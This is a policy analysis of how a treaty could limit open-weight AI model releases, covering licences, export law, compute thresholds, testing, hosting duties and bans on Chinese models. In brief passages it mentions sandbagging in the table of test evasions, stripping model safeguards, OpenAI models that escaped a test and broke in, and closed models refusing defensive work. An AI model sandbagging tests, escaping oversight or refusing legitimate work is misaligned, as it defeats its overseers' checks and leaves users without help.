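Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on Llama. Their paper, published that June, had six authors from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. They further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The result, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters also found that two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft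 maker had used Llama 2 in work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

Meta answered that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. It also said a single outdated model was unimportant given how much China was investing in AI. The company announced no lawsuit.

Meta would first have had to show that the researchers accepted its terms. If their model belonged to the first Llama generation, they could have taken it from the copy that leaked in 2023, without ever being asked to accept them. If Meta had sued in California, it would then have faced the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which generally protects foreign states and their agencies from American courts. The act has an exception for commercial activity, but military research does not fit it well.

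A judgment would also have needed a Chinese court to enforce it. This is possible in ordinary cases, and a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in a private business dispute in 2017. But Chinese law lets judges refuse if a foreign judgment would harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest, and a lawyer could easily argue that an order against the Academy of Military Science would do so.

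The breach became known only through the paper. Meta could not have responded to an army that kept its model secret, and researchers who expect a lawsuit can leave the model's name out of their next paper. Enforcing the clause against those who publish could therefore make violations harder to detect.

Three days after the report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and security agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its policy. It soon did the same for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 for further allies including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The ban on military use thus came to separate friendly states from the rest, much as a treaty would separate parties from non-parties. The exception changed nothing for the Chinese military, but it was useful to the friendly states because their defence ministries'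 lawyers and contractors read licences.

The military also needed Llama less and less. Two months after the Reuters report, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which let Chinese officers use a much better model without breaking anyone's terms. A licence clause thus has the same weakness as a denial that fails to bind even one capable publisher.

### Could a territorial clause bring export law back?

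American export rules exempt published material only if people are free to pass it on without restriction. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences easily meet that condition. A licence that lets people share weights only in party states appears to fail it. On a literal reading, an American developer that added such a restriction would bring its weights under the Export Administration Regulations.

Llama is a borderline case. The duty to pass on a licence and a copyright notice should not matter, because ordinary open-source software carries such duties and the department treats it as published. Excluding EU-based users from the multimodal models is more of a problem, because those users get no right to distribute the weights. A developer could answer that the regulations list posting on a public website as an example of publication, and that files anyone can download are public in practice. No court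 appears to have decided this question for model weights.

If the department took the literal view, it would gain powers that a licence cannot give a company. It could send the developer a letter requiring permission for particular exports, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. American export rules also continue to apply to an item once it is abroad, so a firm in Nairobi that passed the weights to a banned customer could break American law even if it had no contract with the developer. The department would not have to prove a financial loss, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

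The developer would also face new legal risks, because even an item on no control list generally needs a licence for export to embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran, companies on the department's blacklist, and some military users. With an open download page, the developer could hardly avoid supplying them. It would have to control access and block downloads by location just to protect itself.

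As the rules stand, a developer that uses a territorial clause to keep its model from outsiders takes on legal risk that it could avoid by giving the model to everyone. Its lawyers would quickly see that if it deleted the clause and released the model under Apache 2.0, the weights would count as published. Parties that wanted territorial clauses would have to remove this added legal risk, for instance by applying the same export rule to a capable model whatever its licence.

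The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies such as Meta, so a company that chooses to add a territorial clause to its licence raises no free speech issue. If the government ordered developers to add the clause, it would no longer be a private matter, and opponents could challenge the order in much the same way as a rule requiring a licence to publish.

### Firms with something to lose

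Licence terms influence people who expect to be held to them. In the forum discussion *Hunyuan License?*, a user in the EU called Arunderan wondered whether to avoid Tencent's video model altogether because of the territorial clause, although Tencent was very unlikely to sue a hobbyist. Companies have more to lose, and their customers, insurers and auditors may ask about licences long before any dispute reaches court.

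Roughly, a user has reason to obey a clause if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that the developer catches the user and wins, L is what the user would then lose, and G is what it gains by ignoring the clause. With invented numbers, suppose a cloud company in a party state could earn $2 million by serving a model to customers in non-parties. If it had a 20% chance of losing a case that would cost it $30 million, the expected loss would be $6 million, and it would turn those customers away. A ministry in a non-party might gain as much from the model, but with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same loss it would risk only $30,000.

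Licence clauses are therefore best aimed at cloud companies, and Moonshot AI already has one for them. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the K3 threshold of $20 million a year "comically low", because almost every platform that resells models exceeds it. These platforms are easy to find because they have to advertise. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot AI published the weights. A developer in a party state could require such hosts, in its own agreements with them, to refuse customers in non-parties.

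This would matter most for models as large as K3, which many non-party users can run only on rented computers. It would not affect a state with a suitable machine of its own, or a host that had no assets or customers in party states and did not care about being sued.

Licence terms can also determine who pays when something goes wrong. Llama's licence requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues the company over their use or distribution of the model. A similar term could make a contractor that passed weights to a non-party responsible for the resulting claims, which would give the contractor a reason to guard the weights. But a developer could abuse such a term by publishing a dangerous model and blaming the people who download it. If a treaty denies a model to non-parties, its parties should treat offering the model for public download as a violation, even if the licence forbids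 all non-parties to use it.

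## What would a limit on releases by the parties themselves have to contain?

The draft agreements do not yet treat releasing a model for public download as a violation. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a complete treaty text to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. None of its fifteen articles forbids publishing model weights.

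### What the drafts leave out

Several of the articles still affect open-weight models:

| Article | What it requires | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| IV | No training above 10^24 operations, and no further training of older models above 10^23 | Developers may publish anything they may train |
| VI | A presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties | None on downloads |
| VIII | No publishing of prohibited research, such as much more efficient training methods | Could cover a technical report or new code that comes with the weights |
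| IX and X | Interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies, protection for whistleblowers, inspections | Could reveal a planned release, though the release would break no rule |
| XIII | No access to another party's model unless its owner agrees | No right to share models among parties |
| XV | A state that leaves gives up its large chip clusters | No mention of the weights it holds |

The cap on training explains most of the omission. If nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, nobody can publish a new one above that level. For models whose weights are already public, Scher and colleagues try only to prevent large modifications.

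The remaining case is closed models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 66 times the cap, so OpenAI could not train a successor, but it could immediately publish GPT-5's weights. A government might argue that Article I forbids this, because parties may not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". OpenAI could reply that publishing an old model advances nothing. In a separate list of steps governments could take today, Scher and colleagues suggest working with China on standards for open weights to address risks such as biological weapons.

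The Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's plan to reserve advanced chips for states with certified regulation, has no term on published weights either. But the regulation Belfield has in mind could eventually include a "release gate", where officials decide after independent tests whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. If the results were poor, they could demand more tests, further training or stronger safeguards. Stronger safeguards would do little for open weights, because users can remove them. A company that broke the rules could also lose the right to build up large numbers of chips, and this penalty would suit a release limit better.

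*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a cap on training compute and asks how states should relax or leave it. It recommends a five-year agreement that the parties can extend by two years, with withdrawal at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. It does not discuss the release of weights, for which an exit is harder to manage. Developers still need time to train a larger model after a training cap ends, but they can publish all the weights they have held back on the day a release limit ends. A release limit therefore needs its own exit terms. Investment treaties offer a model, since many of them protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends.

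### Ban, licence, delay or tiers

The simplest limit is a ban on publishing any model above a set threshold. Developers would have no official to lobby, and nobody would have to argue over whether a particular upload was lawful. But a ban treats a model good at translation the same as one good at designing pathogens if both are above the threshold. It also gives developers no reason to make a model safer to publish, and American courts might ask why a narrower rule would not do.

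A licence lets a regulator tell the two models apart while the weights are still private. In a treaty, though, each party's regulator would be deciding for the whole world. A government gains from its own firms' success and bears only part of the risk, so it may be lenient, and one lenient regulator is enough. Suppose firms in five party states each apply to publish a similar dangerous model, and each regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one gets through is

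1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

If testers from a second party also had to approve a release, and made their mistakes independently, the chance of wrongly approving it would fall to about 1.2%. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for training, under which inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any run above 10^22 operations. A government could abuse such a veto to hold back a competitor's product, so the treaty should require parties to base every refusal on a published test.

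With a delay, developers could publish any model a fixed time after customers first got hosted access to it. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous the model was. In the meantime, the provider could watch for misuse, and software makers could fix the flaws the model found. If some leading developers stayed outside the treaty and the delay were longer than the lag of two to ten months, outsiders would usually have an equally good model by the time of publication. If every leading developer were inside the treaty, the delay would set the lag, so the parties would be choosing how far behind to keep everyone else.

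Developers might try to start the delay period early by selling access to a handful of customers, so the treaty would have to define first deployment, perhaps as the day the model opened to the general public. A delay also works badly against dangers that do not fade. Programmers can fix a software flaw within a year, but people will be just as vulnerable to a new pathogen a year later.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access, in which a developer may open a model only as far as tests have shown to be safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, under rules like those UK Biobank applies to medical data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that gives them no access to its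 weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier.

Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds. Özcan and colleagues use two decisions from 2025 to illustrate the need for common ones. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons, such as biological weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1's higher scores don't prove that it was dangerous. But there was no shared test to show whether DeepSeek had been careless or Anthropic too cautious.

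The tier for credentialed researchers is the weak part of the scheme, because each of them gets a copy. If 200 research groups held the weights and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 20 groups, the chance that at least one would leak the model would be 18%. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. A sandbox avoids the problem, though it somewhat limits researchers who need to examine a model's internals. For a treaty meant to withhold models, the sandbox is the better choice for any model above the threshold.

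### Old models, derivatives and members' copies

Weights that are already public should be exempt, since banning them would turn ordinary users into offenders without removing any copies from non-parties. Özcan and colleagues would not withdraw existing models either. The exemption needs a cut-off date. If it covered everything public when the treaty took effect, a developer with plenty of warning from the negotiations could publish its best model the week before. The date of signature would be safer, though some firms might still rush to publish before then.

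A developer could also publish a forbidden model in pieces, posting an approved model first and later a small file of changes that turns it into the forbidden one. The rule should therefore cover any file that others could use to rebuild the forbidden model's weights.

A release limit would have to specify which training counts toward a derivative model's total. Counting only the new training would let a firm start from a published model just under the limit and go far past it in small steps, but counting everything back to the original model would require a student to get permission to adapt a large public model to Welsh. Scher and colleagues compromise by allowing up to 10^23 operations of further training on models older than the agreement. Their limit applies to each training run, so a release limit would have to add the runs together.

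Even then, the allowance would be generous. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. The same chips would perform 10^23 operations in about 73 days, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation.

Distillation can make a model more capable with little computation, so a count of operations largely misses the gain. The parties would also have to test what a model can do.

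Members would expect better access to models than non-members get, but Scher and colleagues do not promise it. Hosted access is the safest kind to promise, because the provider can end it if a member leaves the treaty. If members got the weights, every government with a copy would add to the risk of a leak. A member that needed a model for secret work could run it in its own territory, on machines that an international authority could inspect.

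### Why 10^26 operations is too high

Many proposals define a frontier model by its training compute, and the American and Chinese thresholds are both 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A treaty that restricted only models above 10^26 operations would let a developer with Anthropic's methods publish a frontier model.

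backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter replied that the statement covers most of the models and that the largest may have used more. The correction is fair, but it does not rescue the threshold, which would still miss models that had led the field.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that the threshold was supposed to rise over time, so that it would apply to only a few systems. Anthropic now wants a lower one. McCandlish said that a 10^26 test alone could miss capable models, and IT之家 reports that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Even that would miss several well-known open-weight models:

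| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |

Kimi K3 is almost exactly at the 10^25 threshold, and whether it exceeds it depends on how much text Moonshot AI used to train it. A threshold of 10^24 would cover all five models. Scher and colleagues counted only 50 to 100 models above that level in mid-2025. There must be many more by now, but a testing office could probably still handle them.

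Any fixed figure goes out of date as developers become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. To keep catching the same ability, a threshold that starts at T₀ would have to fall after t years to

T = T₀ ÷ 3ᵗ.

A threshold of 10^25 would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 within two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

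*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts could run a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than before. Under this method, Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation, would have justified lowering the threshold to roughly an eleventh of its level. The experts could build on the work of Epoch AI, which already estimates gains in efficiency by combining its index of model capabilities with compute data.

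### Compute, size, rank or ability

A treaty could also set the limit by a model's number of weights (parameters), its rank in the world, or what it can do in tests.

| Test | Cost | Ways around it | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, if the records are honest | Understate the total, train more efficiently, distil | Before training |
| Number of weights | Very low | Build a slightly smaller model, distil | Before training |
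| World rank | Moderate, because someone must test every leading model | Pick a favourable ranking, underperform on purpose | After training, and it keeps changing |
| Tested ability | High | Underperform on purpose, hide skills that further training would bring out | After training |

Compute is easy to measure but hard for outsiders to confirm, because most leading developers keep their totals secret from competitors. The number of weights in a model is easier to confirm but is a weaker indicator of danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best closed model on know-how relevant to biological weapons. It has about 120 billion weights, so a threshold of 2 trillion, about 17 times that number, would not cover it.

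In practice, a rank test delays release for an unpredictable time, since a developer could publish once enough better models existed. But being overtaken by ten others does not make a model safer. Public rankings also omit unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) counted three of these in charts that Anthropic published in December, the latest well ahead of the company's best public model. If officials included such models, a company could push its own public model down the list by building better ones in private.

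Tests of ability come closest to measuring what the parties care about, but they are the most expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Such a study needs volunteers and supervision, and a developer would have to wait for the result.

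Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, as temperature has in degrees Celsius. That matters less for a treaty than for a forecast, because a legal limit only has to put a model above or below a line. Lewis's more serious point is that every score measures something related to ability, not ability itself. A model could stay under the limit on a general index and still be excellent at one dangerous task, so the tests should cover particular dangers separately.

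OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A release limit based on loss would take no account of the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what a downloader could do with them.

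The strongest argument for using compute to limit training is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Scher and colleagues settle for compute for this reason, though they would prefer to limit training by ability. A limit on releases can use ability, because others can test the finished model while its weights stay on the developer's machines. The parties could therefore use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones developers may publish. Testers would have to remove the safeguards and train the model further before judging it, since downloaders can do both.

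### Duties on hosting sites

The treaty could require sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope to check for a licence before they make a large model public. File size would be a workable first filter. At half a byte per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes about 60 gigabytes, while the median model that people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 would take less than one gigabyte even at two bytes per weight. Checking only files above 50 gigabytes would therefore spare nearly all users. Developers could split or compress their files to stay under the limit, so sites would have to add up the parts.

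Automatic checks on uploads already exist. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a security tool that has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models through its link with Hugging Face. Guardian looks for problems such as hidden backdoors but does not measure a model's capabilities, so Hugging Face would still have to rely on the licence.

After a release that breaches the limit, hosting sites would have to remove copies of the model. They can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so to find altered copies they would need to compare the weights. Cloud companies that run models for customers should have the same duty. BitTorrent has no central operator who could be ordered to remove copies. These duties would therefore work best against careless uploads and would barely slow a determined publisher.

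### Catching a breach before the upload

Finding a breach after publication is easy, because the publisher wants people to find the file. By then it is too late. On a connection of ten gigabits a second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes

(1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits a second ≈ 1,250 seconds,

or about 21 minutes. Scher and colleagues would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors, after the United States and China had both agreed to send them. In that time, the same connection could send out 69 copies, and everyone who received one could pass it on.

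Inspectors therefore have to notice a planned release while the weights are still inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Such evaluators might well spot preparations for a release, which are hard to hide. For example, software for training Kimi K3 further was ready on the day its weights came out, so some programmers must have started work earlier.

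Employees may notice a planned release even sooner. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a confidentiality agreement could not stop them from reporting a violation, and parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But employees who reported a planned release would get that protection only if the treaty made the release a violation.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that run a model would slow any attempt to copy it. At ten megabits a second, copying Kimi K3 would take two weeks, but the machines could still send customers about 300,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. Guards would also have to control storage devices, because the whole model fits on a single large drive.

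The authority needs a way to trace anonymous releases to their source. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body demand copies of a model during and after training, which it could compare with a leaked file. But a store of every party's best models would be a very attractive target for thieves. It would be safer to leave the models with their developers and compare the leaked file with them there.

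Punishment after publication can only deter the next release. The threat of losing access to chips would worry a leading developer, but it would do little to deter a company that was about to close.

### A specimen clause

In this illustration, which does not come from any draft treaty, Annex A would list easy-to-run tests that bring small but capable models under the rule, and Annex B would list dangerous abilities.

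A limit could bar each party from publishing the weights of a covered model, or any file from which others could rebuild them, and from allowing anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, unless the treaty's authority has certified the model for release. It could cover any model whose training took 10^24 operations or more, including the training of any model it derives from, and any model that exceeds the level set for any test in Annex A. Within 60 days of an application, testers from two parties would examine the model without its safeguards and after further training. The authority would certify it if both found that it stays below every limit in Annex B. Weights that were public on the date of signature would be exempt, as would models derived from exempt or certified weights with less than 10^23 operations of further training in total. Companies in party states that host or run models for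 others would have to refuse covered models that are neither certified nor exempt, and remove copies within 24 hours of notice. A party that leaves the treaty would remain bound by these rules for five years for models that existed when it left.

The compute figure in paragraph 2 depends on records the developer keeps. The tests in Annex A are meant to catch distilled models, but they work only if someone runs them, and a developer with a small model has a strong incentive not to.

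Sixty days may be too short to run a trial with novices, and too long for a company to wait when its competitors outside the treaty are a few months behind. Either of the two testing parties could also report a false result to block a release for commercial reasons, unless the annex were precise enough to expose it.

Paragraph 4 does not restrict ordinary users, so they could make a model more dangerous. Engineers took less than a day to make Kimi K3 a better coding agent, and someone could probably make it better at cyber attacks just as quickly.

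The authority could not usefully revoke a certificate after the model's release, because anyone who wanted a copy would already have one. Scher and colleagues warn that people may discover new ways of prompting an old model that make it perform much better, so a model that passed every test in 2027 might fail the same tests in 2028.

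## Can parties keep out models released by states that stay outside?

A release limit has no effect on a developer whose government never signed the treaty. If that developer publishes a model the treaty would have barred, the parties can still close their own markets to it. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent. Its parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties three years before all of them had to stop selling CFCs to non-parties. In the second half of 2026, Americans argued over whether to shut out Chinese open-weight models similarly.

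### What an import ban would cost the developer

CFC producers outside the Montreal Protocol lost sales when parties refused to buy from them. A developer that gives its weights away loses no sales when a party bans the download, but it may lose the income that the free model brings in. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Alibaba's free Qwen models as a way to draw customers to its cloud business. Moonshot AI's revenue from hosted access has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3 came out.

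Whether a ban would slow the next model depends on how much of this income comes from party states. Roughly, the developer can afford its next model if

(1 − s) × R + G ≥ K,

where R is its income, s is the share of that income from parties, G is money from investors or its own government, and K is the cost of the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns $500 million, 60% of it from parties, and that the next model costs $300 million. After the ban it has $200 million left, so someone else must provide $100 million. A government that wants its country's models to spread abroad might happily pay that.

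People in other non-parties could keep their copies and download the next release. The ban would affect them mainly if they run the model on a party's computers. Few of them own machines large enough for Kimi K3, so forbidding the parties' cloud companies to run it for anyone, including foreign customers, would keep many of them from using it in practice. A rule that covered only domestic customers would not withhold the model from outsiders.

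An import ban would also change the decision to join. In the earlier example, a state joined if the advantage of frontier access over the best open model, F − O, was greater than the cost of complying, C. If staying out also costs its firms sales worth M in the parties' markets, it joins if

F − O + M > C.

With F at 100, O at 70 and C at 40, the state joins once M exceeds 10. M is close to zero for a country without AI firms and highest for one whose developers sell a lot abroad. Import bans therefore put the most pressure on the states that are least influenced by being denied models. The pressure lasts only while the developer hopes to regain the market, so the parties should offer to lift the ban if the developer's government joins.

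### The American argument over Kimi K3

The US government was already considering action against Chinese developers before K3 appeared. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions for extracting the abilities of American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign firms that others need an export licence to supply. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

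Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and of using restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". A Moonshot AI executive had denied distillation on 21 July and credited K3's gains to its own design.

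Fable 5 is unlikely to have contributed much, because Anthropic released it on 9 June, 37 days before the K3 announcement, and the Commerce Department's June directive kept it offline for about half of that time. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Lambert thought it had probably not been used as a teacher model. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor with little reason to flatter Moonshot AI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot AI could still have distilled older models. A ban based on what a model can do would avoid this dispute, because testers can examine the published weights without knowing how the developer made them.

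Officials also suggested a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements, warning letters from regulators and a declaration of national emergency, which would let the president restrict commercial dealings. By early September the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Industry responded quickly. On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups urged President Trump not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. Two days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open models. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral AI. OpenAI and Google soon signed, and the total reached 77 by 28 July. In September Sharma put the total at more than 230, not including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

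Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he rejected the letter's claim that openness reliably favours defenders. He called for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them.

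The US government's position was unclear. On 24 July, while officials were threatening Moonshot AI, the United States signed a statement with 20 other Pacific economies in Chengdu, China, that endorsed open-source AI with strong security, according to theCUBE Research.

### What the government adopted

Sharma writes that the restrictions Congress had enacted by September applied only to government purchasing and systems. For example, a defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies reached 188 firms in June 2026. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reported that the listed firms would lose the right to contract directly with the department at the end of that month. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The ban may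 not stop a defence supplier from downloading Alibaba's Qwen models, since doing so requires no contract between Alibaba and the Pentagon.

A Commerce Department rule on chips and remote computing took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers. The rule would cover the sort of arrangement in Thailand that Kratsios alleged. It may make K3's successors harder to train, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading them.

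The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models the next day. It found that businesses across the American economy already use these models, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at a price buyers want. The report first recommends building one. It also recommends finding out which models are running, penalising illicit extraction and working with allies.

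The report compares the models to Huawei telephone equipment, which was cheap and worked, so American carriers kept buying it after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. The work is still unfinished. Replacing a model should usually be cheaper because no equipment has to be removed from towers. Finding it may be harder, since a Chinese model can go unnoticed inside another company's software.

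Putting a developer on the Entity List does not stop firms from using its open-weight models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is on the list, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 in July to investigate a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped a test. American closed models had refused to analyse the attack data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The listing restricts what others may send to Zhipu, and a firm that downloads GLM-5.2 sends Zhipu nothing. Adding Moonshot AI to the list would not have kept out K3 either.

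Sanctions could bar Americans from doing business with a developer, including signing the hosting agreement that K3's licence requires. They would be a much weaker basis for banning downloads of its models. The American emergency-powers law exempts imports of informational materials, and courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. Sharma also thinks an outright download ban may be unlawful.

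### Safety review as a condition of entry

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would make access to the American market conditional on a safety review for every capable model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. He opposes banning open-weight models as a class. The government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy thinks this omission is also a diplomatic mistake, because it lets Chinese developers enter the market without offering anything in return and gives their government less reason to cooperate on AI risks.

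*Regulate, Don't Ban* sets out a similar scheme, in which testers would look for dangers in cyber security, biological weapons and loss of human control. The regulator could withdraw its approval if later tests found a problem. China could hardly object in principle, since companies must already satisfy its internet regulator before offering a model to the Chinese public, though those checks concern the content of the model's answers.

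The EU already sets conditions for AI models offered in its market. According to ComplexDiscovery, developers that publish weights under an open-source licence are exempt from two of the four main duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models. They lose this exemption if the model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Kimi K3 is roughly at the threshold, so it could be an early test of whether the Commission can make a Chinese developer comply after it has published a model's weights.

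This approach is attractive for a treaty because outsiders' models would have to pass the same tests as the parties' own. It also resembles the Protocol's exception for non-parties that follow the rules. The US government could not impose such a review under the June executive order, which expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so Congress would have to authorise it.

Critics say that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. Reviewers can answer this objection by testing the model without its safeguards, as a release limit would require. MacCarthy instead replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by further training or distillation. His answer is weaker because a closed model's provider can cut off a customer who does this.

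The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made a tougher proposal in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security. The US government would test Chinese models and publish the results quickly. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. CNAS estimates regular testing would cost $60 million a year. The standards institute that houses CAISI would then write voluntary standards. Cloud companies could adopt them to reassure customers, and the government could later make them binding through its contracts.

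The Commerce Department would base restrictions on that evidence. It could designate one developer, as it did in 2024 when it prohibited the Russian firm Kaspersky's antivirus software, or a whole category, as in its January 2025 rule on Chinese connected cars. CNAS also recommends tightening chip controls and punishing distillation. It expects a hurried ban to fail because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

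Publishing the evidence first makes a restriction easier for allies to accept and for courts to uphold. The proposed standards would suit a treaty less well because they would measure a model's agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions as well as its security flaws. CNAS says no Chinese model would come close to passing. Beijing would never sign a treaty with that test in it, and other governments might reasonably see it as protectionism. A narrower test for dangerous abilities would leave China a way to comply.

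### Does a ban bind only the law-abiding?

MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He writes that governments have banned guns and improved public safety anyway, and that they also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, though such material is as easy to copy as weights.

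The comparison with guns is weak because someone has to make and deliver each gun. Illegal images are a closer comparison, but a ban on them aims to reduce the number of copies and viewers, so removing most copies achieves most of its purpose. If a model can help design a pathogen, an attacker may need only one copy. Peng's objection is therefore strong against an import ban meant to stop attackers.

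The objection that a ban binds only people who obey the law is much weaker if the purpose is economic pressure. Most paying customers obey the law, so the developer would still lose most of its income from that market. The parties would also lose cheap models and defensive tools such as the one Hugging Face used. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warns that a categorical ban could also weaken competition at home, and suggests regulating conduct instead of code.

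### Where the parties could enforce it

An import rule needs someone to enforce it against, and border guards are no use with a file. The main candidates differ a lot in reach:

| Enforcement point | What a party could order | Whom it would stop | How they could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Refuse to run the model for anyone | Users without large machines | Buy machines or rent from a non-party's cloud |
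| App stores | Remove the developer's app | Most phone users | Use the website |
| Public procurement | Keep the model out of government systems and contracts | Agencies and their suppliers | Buy software that contains the model without knowing it |
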